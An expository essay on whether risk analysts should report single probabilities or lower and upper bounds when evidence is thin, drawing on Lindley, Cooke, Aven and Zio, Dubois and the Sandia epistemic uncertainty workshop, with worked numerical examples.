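Many risk analysts think interval methods are unnecessary. They accept that evidence about rare failures is often thin, but think ordinary probability already handles thin evidence and a second number only makes a report harder to read. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, report that risk assessors have not broadly accepted the alternatives to ordinary probability. Much of the dispute is about what decision-makers need from risk analysts.

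### The case for one number

In 2000 the statistician Dennis Lindley called Walley's theory more complicated than ordinary probability and thought the complication unnecessary. He had not yet met a case where one probability was inadequate and a pair of numbers solved the problem. The slides of a round table, *What are imprecise probabilities good for*, reproduce the passage.

Lindley also held that probability contains a measure of its own precision. Flage and colleagues describe a notation of his that shows what this could mean. A person gives probability 1/2 both to success in an experiment that nobody has tried and to heads on an ordinary coin, but writes the second as 100/200 because they know far more about coins. If we read the denominators as imaginary earlier trials, ten successes in a row move the first probability to 11/12, or 0.92, and the second only to 110/210, or 0.52. So the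 difference in knowledge affects how far each probability moves. However, someone who receives only the figure 1/2 can't see that difference, and Flage and colleagues point out that Lindley's notation takes two numbers, just as an interval does.

In *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly*, O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They attribute imprecision to elicitation, the process of questioning experts to turn their knowledge into probabilities. Their method quantifies this imprecision and keeps the whole calculation within probability theory.

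*Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* (Aven and Zio, 2010) quotes a textbook in which José Bernardo and Adrian Smith compare a probability to an instrument reading. A physicist who can only tell that a length lies between 3.126 and 3.135 writes 3.13 and calculates as if that figure were exact.

The comparison works when the error is small, and here it is below 0.2%. The error can be much larger for a failure probability between 0.0001 and 0.001, whose midpoint, 0.00055, is 5.5 times too high if the true value is at the lower end. If two identical valves in parallel each have a failure probability of 0.001, squaring the midpoint understates the pair's failure probability by a factor of 3.3.

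### Cooke's demand for definitions

*The anatomy of the squizzel* (Cooke, 2004) raises a more basic objection. Cooke asked the computer scientist Didier Dubois, a leading advocate of alternatives to probability, how many legs a squizzel has. Dubois answered that Cooke should first say what a squizzel is. Cooke has the same response when someone states a "degree of possibility" without an operational definition, a rule connecting the mathematical quantity to something observable.

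The statistician Leonard Savage gave such a rule for subjective probability. Suppose John may choose one of two lottery tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next football World Cup, the other pays $10,000 if the USA does, and either pays $100 otherwise. If John picks the French ticket, his degree of belief in a French win is at least as high as in an American one. Savage proved that if a person's choices satisfy a few axioms, such as never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, exactly one probability distribution represents all those choices.

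Cooke shows what can go wrong without a definition. Some fuzzy methods give "A and B" the smaller of the degrees for A and for B. Suppose an email arrives from an unknown Quincy, who is a man with degree 1/2 and a woman with degree 1/2. The rule then makes Quincy both a man and a woman with degree 1/2. Fréchet's limits correctly use the same minimum, but only as an upper bound.

Cooke's examples are fuzzy membership and possibility, and the paper does not discuss Walley. Lower and upper probabilities do have an operational definition, based on the prices at which someone would buy and sell a bet. Aven and Zio add a definition that doesn't involve money. An interval of 0.2 to 0.5 means the assessor finds the event more likely than drawing a marked ball from an urn where 20% are marked, and less likely than drawing one where 50% are.

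Cooke also credits Dubois with a serious attempt to define possibility through choices, but thinks it has an odd consequence. Under this definition, someone who prefers $100 to a coin toss that wins or loses $1 million must also prefer $100 to a toss that pays either $1 million or $99. The worst-case rule for sets of distributions avoids this, because if everyone agrees that the coin is fair, the second toss has an expected value of about $500,000 under every distribution in the set.

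The criticism does apply to ranges that nobody explains, such as the one on the pump's data sheet, which could mean four different things. It applies equally to unexplained single figures. In a 2019 talk, *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Terje Aven said that communication about risk will fail if nobody can say what "probability" means.

### What the decision-maker wants to know

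Aven has argued both for and against giving decision-makers intervals. *On the Need for Restricting the Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessments* (Aven, 2010) considers the complaint that probabilities are too precise when knowledge is poor. Aven thinks this complaint assumes that a risk assessment should report the true risk. If the purpose is instead to describe the analysts' own uncertainty, Aven argues, intervals often give too little support for a decision.

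Aven and Zio illustrate the point with a fault tree for a standby system in a nuclear reactor. The unknown is q, the system's failure probability on demand within a 31-day period. The evidence justified probability distributions for some component failure rates but only triangular fuzzy numbers for others. The table shows the results of three calculations.

| How the analysts describe the failure rates | What they can conclude about q |
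|---|---|
| A probability distribution for each | Mean 0.018, and a 95% chance that q is below 0.060 |
| A fuzzy number for each | At least a 95% chance that q is between 0.0012 and 0.0725 |
| A mixture, according to the evidence | At least a 95% chance that q is below 0.048, and a chance of 21% to 61% that q is at most 0.01 |

A manager who wants q to be at most 0.01 learns from the mixed analysis that the chance of this is between 21% and 61%. Aven and Zio think the manager may fairly ask for the analysts' own probability, because the analysts have studied the system and know how to turn their knowledge into probabilities, and the manager knows that other analysts might disagree.

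How much the interval hinders a decision depends on the question, though. If a manager wants at least 95% confidence that q is below 0.05, the mixed analysis clearly shows that this requirement is met.

The first calculation gives a 95% value of 0.060, higher than the 0.048 that the mixed analysis guarantees. If the mixed analysis had allowed for the first calculation's distributions, with the same assumptions about dependence, its cautious figure would have been at least 0.060. So the two calculations must rest on different assumptions about the components. An analysis that produces intervals isn't necessarily more cautious than one that produces a single figure.

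Aven and Zio also describe a stricter method that Scott Ferson and Lev Ginzburg proposed in 1996. The analyst uses probability distributions only for quantities whose variability can be measured, and intervals for everything else. Aven and Zio report the criticism that the resulting ranges are often very wide and leave out what the experts think.

Dubois (2010), in *Representation, Propagation, and Decision Issues in Risk Analysis Under Incomplete Probabilistic Information*, replies that analysts need not choose between a purely objective range and a full set of subjective distributions. Both analyses are useful, and intermediate methods, such as a fuzzy number with a most plausible value, can record an expert's judgement without adding precision the expert did not give.

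### Being subjective at the start or at the end

Dubois and Guyonnet (2011), in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, accept that someone has to make a subjective judgement but want it made as late as possible. In their example, drinking water contains a solvent that may cause cancer, and the health authority accepts an added cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 for an exposed person. The data are sufficient to give distributions for the solvent's concentration and for how long people live in the area. Experts can give only a range and a most plausible value for the amount people drink, the days of exposure per year and the solvent's toxicity.

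If the analyst assumes a distribution for every input, the risk has a 95% chance of being below the limit. If the analyst represents the three poorly known inputs as fuzzy numbers instead, the chance is between 62% and 100%. The authority could pay for better data. If it can't, it could use Dubois and Guyonnet's "confidence index", which applies Hurwicz's weighting to the pessimistic and optimistic results. With two-thirds of the weight on the pessimistic side, the index is 80%.

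The index depends on both the weight and how the analyst combines the results. Dubois and Guyonnet average the two risk values at each level of probability. Averaging the two probabilities, 62% and 100%, with the same weights would give 75%. They prefer their version because the other adds spread that the evidence does not contain. An arbitrary choice remains, as in Cattaneo's objection to the imprecise Dirichlet model, but the decision-maker can see it next to both bounds. It is also a choice about how cautious to be, which a health authority should make, rather than one about the shape of a distribution for a solvent's toxicity, which it should not.

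The other argument for intervals is that assuming distributions makes uncertainties about separate quantities cancel out. For example, a system might need all ten of its valves, each with an unknown failure probability between 0.0001 and 0.001. To meet the requirement, the ten probabilities must add up to at most 0.008.

| What the analyst assumes | Chance that the total exceeds 0.008 |
|---|---|
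| Each value in the range equally likely, separately for each valve | 0.08% |
| Each value equally likely, but all ten valves share it | 22% |
| Only the range | Anything from 0 to 100% |

In the first row, the simulation treats the uncertainties about the ten valves as independent, so high values for some valves offset low values for others. This is wrong if the valves come from one batch.

Supporters of single probabilities know about this problem. Cooke describes a study of nitrogen oxide emissions from about two million Dutch petrol cars without catalytic converters. If the uncertainties about individual cars are independent, the total is almost certainly between 74.9 and 75.1 million kilograms a year. If they are completely dependent, the 90% range is 11.4 to 137.1 million. The study assumed a rank correlation of only 0.04 between two random cars. Even that gives a correlation of 0.99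 between two groups of 10,000 cars, because the individual differences average out and the shared uncertainty does not.

A careful analyst can represent shared ignorance with one distribution. The first row of the table is wrong because it assumes independence, as a simulation does unless the analyst specifies otherwise. But replacing that assumption requires someone to supply the degree of dependence, and for ten valves of unknown origin there may be no evidence for it.

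Coolen and Utkin likewise object that precise models need extra assumptions whose effects are often hidden. An analyst working with bounds can add the assumptions one at a time and see how each narrows the range. If two of them conflict, the calculation fails because no distribution satisfies both, whereas averaging two conflicting reports produces a number that doesn't reveal the conflict. Coolen and Utkin admit that with limited information the bounds quickly become very wide as the problem grows.

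### The strength of knowledge behind a number

Flage and colleagues think Lindley's position suits a person who both assesses the risk and makes the decision. Such a person can act on their own beliefs and knows how well founded they are. In practice, a politician or plant manager usually commissions the assessment from experts, and residents and regulators read it too. These readers don't share the analysts' background knowledge, so they can trust two identical probabilities equally even when one rests on abundant data and the other on a guess.

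Flage and colleagues therefore want every probability to come with a description of the knowledge behind it. They call that knowledge weak if at least one of these is true:

- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.
- Nobody understands the phenomena well, or the models predict poorly.

Knowledge is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree and the models are accurate. Anything between strong and weak is medium.

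A label like this warns the reader, but a manager who reads "0.0005, weak knowledge" cannot tell whether the true figure is more likely to be 0.0004 or 0.05. Flage and colleagues partly address this problem by also testing how much the result changes if an assumption is wrong. In their example, an analyst assumes that a gas leak in a process plant ignites at once, and then calculates the expected number of deaths if it ignites after 30 seconds.

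Suppose the expected number of deaths per leak is 0.2 with immediate ignition and 3 with delayed ignition, and the plant's limit is 0.5. If a share d of leaks ignite late, the plant meets the limit when

0.2(1 − d) + 3d ≤ 0.5,

which means that d is at most about 11%. The analyst can report the 0.2, the assumption behind it and this break-even share, and engineers can then discuss whether more than one leak in nine ignites late. The manager gets a single probability and a range in the same report. Hejduk and colleagues did something similar for satellites when they labelled a low collision probability "no conclusion" if the tracking data were poor.

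### Is it easier to agree on two bounds than on one number?

Flage and colleagues suspect that experts may find it no easier to agree on a lower and an upper probability than on a single one, although intervals are meant to help when experts disagree. Their example is a quantity that can be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. An analyst who knows little about it has to assign four probabilities, since the fifth follows from the others. Using intervals takes up to ten numbers, and each can feel just as arbitrary. In Flage and colleagues' experience, assessors need a lot of training before they are comfortable with intervals.

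They recommend intervals when the expert's knowledge already comes in that form. For example, an expert might give upper probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 for the values 1, 2, 4 and 5, and say there is no evidence for or against the value 3. The analyst can then give 3 the interval from 0 to 1 and set the other lower bounds to 0. It is still worth checking what the bounds imply together. If the expert had given an upper probability of 0.1 for each of the four values, the value 3 would have a probability of at least 0.6, which contradicts the claim to know nothing about it.

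How hard it is for experts to agree on two bounds depends on what the decision requires them to agree about. Suppose one engineer is sure that a valve's failure probability is between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and another that it is between 0.0003 and 0.001. Both can be right if the true value is between 0.0003 and 0.0005, whereas two exact figures, such as 0.0003 and 0.0004, can't both be right. Dubois and Guyonnet make the same point about experts whose bounds differ without conflicting. The engineers may never agree on the narrowest justified range, but to decide whether the valve meets a limit of 0.002, they need to agree only that its failure probability is below 0.002, and they already do.

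Flage and colleagues also describe a case where bounds are clearly easier to agree on than a single probability. Experts agree on P(A given X), the probability of an event A for each value of some condition X, and on the lowest and highest possible X, but not on how likely the values of X are. If P(A given X) rises with X, they can agree that the overall probability of A lies between its values at those two extremes.

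Engineers can agree on an interval but disagree on a single probability. For example, a valve's failure probability in laboratory tests is 0.0001 at 20 °C and 0.001 at 60 °C. An engineer who thinks the room is nearly always cool puts the probability at about 0.0001, while one who thinks it is at 60 °C half the time and at 20 °C otherwise puts it at 0.00055. Both accept the range from 0.0001 to 0.001 because they agree on the laboratory results and the two possible temperatures.

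Flage and colleagues warn that such a range can be very wide, but one more agreed fact may narrow it a lot. Suppose the failure probability rises linearly with temperature, so it is 0.000325 at 30 °C, and according to the plant's log the room is warmer than 30 °C at most a tenth of the time. The upper bound is then 0.9 × 0.000325 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.0004, even if the engineers disagree about everything else.

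### The Sandia challenge problems

In August 2002, Sandia National Laboratories held a workshop in Albuquerque to see whether the rival methods would give different answers to the same problems. *Challenge problems* (Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues, 2004) set out two systems. One was the formula (a + b)^a, in six versions with better or worse information about a and b. The other was a mass on a spring with a damper. The organisers reasoned that if people with radically different views reached the same answers, their debates were purely philosophical.

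Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues report in *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop* that participants used probability theory, probability boxes, fuzzy sets, information-gap models and several other methods. They disagreed about methods and fundamentals but largely agreed about the answers. The main technical source of error was that a appears twice in the expression (a + b)^a. If a is between 0.1 and 1 and b is between 0 and 1, step-by-step interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.1 to 2, while the correct range is 0.692 to 2. Most presenters avoided this error, and one who had first interpreted the repetition differently later agreed with the others.

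The agreement does not settle what to tell a decision-maker, because the organisers had asked participants to concentrate on the uncertainty and not on decisions. Suppose a designer needs the result to stay below 1.5. An analyst who treats a and b as independent, with every value in their ranges equally likely, finds an 8% chance that the result is higher. An analyst who uses only the ranges can conclude only that the chance is between 0 and 100%. Both put the result between 0.692 and 2, but the first may approve the design and the second will not.

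Participants also disagreed about whether anyone ever knows only that a parameter lies in an interval. O'Hagan wrote beforehand that this never happens in real situations, and called such cases "non-problems". The organisers replied with examples, such as a component that an inspector finds working in January and broken in July, where the record shows only that it failed between the two visits. They also thought that analysts should sometimes believe an engineer who says they know only an interval.

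The inspection example fits the record itself, but an engineer who knows that the component wears out may have reason to think a later failure more likely. Intervals can also be wrong. Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin warned that an interval from an expert or from data may not contain every possible value.

Cooke has the most practical evidence for the probability side. His group at Delft has taken part in more than 10,000 elicitations, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanic eruptions, and has never encountered a situation like the challenge problems. Experts had no trouble expressing their beliefs as probability distributions. Cooke suggests that reports of experts who could not do so reflect the analyst's attitude.

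But Cooke also says that experts generally try to conform to whatever format the analyst suggests. If so, their willingness to supply a distribution doesn't show that they had one in mind. A better argument is that the Delft group tests its experts with questions whose answers the analysts can check, and gives more weight to the experts whose distributions are accurate and informative. The weighted combination usually did better than both a simple average and the best single expert. A test of intervals must also count their width, because a range of 0 to 1 for a probability can never be wrong.

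Sandia later set another challenge on how to validate models. Roy, Oberkampf and Patil (2016) responded with probability boxes, representing variability with probability distributions and most of what they did not know with intervals.

### Evidence that the methods help

Solving a test problem is not evidence that a method leads to better decisions. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA looked for such evidence for their 2017 paper, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. An assurance argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough to use. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in its conclusion. Some of these techniques use ordinary probability, and others use belief functions, which are related to lower and upper probabilities.

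Graydon and Holloway found that inventors of techniques for quantifying confidence usually supported them with a worked example that gave a plausible result, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. They showed that the techniques could give implausible results in other examples, and concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Their criticism applies to techniques that give a single number as well as to those that give a pair.

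Presentation may matter as much as the choice of method. Aven and Zio find most published attempts to use the alternatives extremely hard to understand, and think decision-makers would typically reject them. They advise leaving out technical terms and explaining every result as a probability. For the reactor system, the analysts could write: "We are at least 95% sure that the system would fail fewer than 48 times in 1,000 demands. The chance that it would fail at most 10 times in 1,000 is between 21% and 61%, because for some components we have only a range and a most plausible value." They could then give their own best figure for that chance and their reasons for it.
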